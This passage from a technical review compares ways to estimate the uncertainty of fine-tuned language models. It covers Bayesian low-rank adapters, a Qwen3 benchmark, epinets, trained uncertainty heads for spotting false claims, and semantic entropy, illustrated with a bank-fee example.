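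DALorRA's average ECE on the six familiar datasets was 4.1%, slightly better than BLoB's. When Zhang and colleagues instead dropped a fixed number of components at random, the results were worse even with the best number, which differed between tasks. So learning the masks mattered, as well as moving them. With ten draws, DALorRA was still six to eight times slower at test time than an ordinary adapter.

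A user who already has a trained adapter may not need to train another. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that adds Gaussian noise to the trained adapter, raising a single noise scale as far as possible without losing too much performance on a reference dataset. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the method's average ECE was 4.9%, nearly as low as BLoB's.

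### A wider test on Qwen3

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, question whether the usual datasets can show the benefits of Bayesian adapters. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, as well as versions that also read images. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. When the pretrained model can already answer the questions, they argue, a Bayesian adapter becomes a compute-intensive way to calibrate it. On OBQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization at every model size. The plots for that test leave out MC dropout.

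Their other tests do include it. With Qwen3-8B on Winogrande, Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than ordinary adapters when training data were scarce, but the scores of all the methods converged as the dataset grew. This pattern is expected if the Bayesian methods capture epistemic uncertainty, but it would also appear if they only limit overfitting.

MC dropout did best in active learning, where the model's uncertainty determines which examples are labeled for training. The task was to match a plotted curve to its formula, and each round added labels for the ten examples with the highest uncertainty. MC dropout performed about as well as BLoB. ScalaBL, an earlier method from some of the same researchers that makes only eight numbers per adapter random, did especially well. Laplace-LoRA did poorly, perhaps because there were too few examples to estimate F well. It also needed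 far more memory than the other methods on large models.

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. They consider Bayesian adapters more useful when the base model knows little about the subject and labels are scarce.

### Adding an epinet

Random adapters still require repeated passes through the whole model. An epinet, a design by Osband and his co-authors, can put the randomness in a small added network instead. It reads the large model's hidden vector h together with a random index z, and adds its output to the logits:

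logits = base model(x) + epinet(h, z)

The base model computes h once, and the epinet then runs with many values of the index z. If one value raises the logit for "lost card" by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the disagreement indicates uncertainty, as it would in an ensemble. Epinets usually contain a fixed random part that makes the outputs for different indices disagree before training. Training should remove this disagreement where the data determine the answer and leave it elsewhere.

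*Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) tested BERT with an epinet on MNLI sentence pairs and reported a significant improvement in final accuracy. Better accuracy is only indirect evidence about uncertainty, and BERT is a small classifier by current standards. An epinet that takes h as input is also vulnerable to feature collapse.

### Training a head to spot mistakes

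An uncertainty head is another small network that takes the model's internal values as input, but it has no random index. Engineers train it on examples of right and wrong answers, and it outputs an uncertainty score in one pass.

*ALIEN* (2025), whose method was first called AdUE, copies the output layer of a fine-tuned classifier and uses the copy to compute an uncertainty score. The score starts as the entropy of the classifier's predictions, and further training adjusts it to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. The copied layer increases the parameter count by 0.002% to 0.5%, and the paper reports better error detection and a lower ECE than the methods it is compared with. But a layer trained this way learns from the classifier's mistakes on familiar data, which unfamiliar inputs may not resemble.

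*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) trains heads to flag individual false claims in generated text. An automatic pipeline labels the false claims in the training examples, which makes large training sets possible, but the heads can learn the pipeline's errors. The paper reports that the heads outperform other methods on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts and generalise well across subjects and languages.

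That is evidence of transfer, but it doesn't guarantee that a head will work on the bank's questions. The head is a classifier, so it can be wrong with high confidence on inputs far from its training data. If most of the mistakes in that data involved obscure people, for instance, the head might learn to flag rare names and miss an invented fee. The bank would need some labelled answers of its own to test it.

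The choice of internal signal also affects what a head can detect. *ChainUQ* (2026) criticises most existing heads for pooling the whole answer into one representation, which mixes the conclusion with the reasoning behind it. Its method scores the conclusion first, then adjusts the score based on how consistent the reasoning is. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) looks for a signal in attention heads, the parallel attention steps within a layer. The model already computes these, but reading them requires the same access to its internals as a hidden-state probe.

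### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Semantic entropy needs neither dropout nor access to the weights. As *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes it, the method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model trained to recognise implication.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

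Suppose a customer asks what a replacement card costs, and the possible answers are "It's £5" and "Five pounds", each with a probability of 0.3, and "The fee is £5" and "It's free", each with a probability of 0.2. The entropy over the four wordings is 1.97 bits. If we group the answers by meaning, £5 has a probability of 0.8 and free has a probability of 0.2, so the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. If the last answer also meant £5, the entropy over meanings would be zero, but the entropy over wordings would still be 1.97 bits.

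When a closed model doesn't return probabilities, one can use the share of sampled answers in each group instead. The method still takes several generations per question, and comparing ten answers in both directions takes up to 90 checks.

The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time. If every sampled answer gives a fee of £5 and the real fee is £8, semantic entropy is zero. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that, when uncertainty is split in the usual way into aleatoric and epistemic parts, semantic entropy is the aleatoric part under a single model. The label "aleatoric" can mislead, because a model may spread its probability over several fees only because it never learned the right one, and more data would fix that. The epistemic part depends on how much different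 plausible models disagree about the meaning, which the paper describes as particularly hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters.

In principle, MC dropout or a Bayesian adapter could supply those different models. One would sample several answers from each masked network, group all the answers by meaning, and calculate the mutual information between the answer's meaning and the mask. With ten masks and ten answers per mask, this requires generating 100 answers per question.

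Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler version on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. They measured confidence by how often answers from different draws of the adapter matched exactly after standardising the text. DALorRA separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 82.1%, and BLoB with 81.9%. They did not compare these with MC dropout or semantic entropy. Samplawski and colleagues' benchmark includes MC dropout but not semantic entropy or trained heads, and they note that an existing benchmark of uncertainty methods for language models leaves out Bayesian methods. So none of these comparisons shows whether MC dropout on a current open-weight model would catch false answers that semantic entropy misses.
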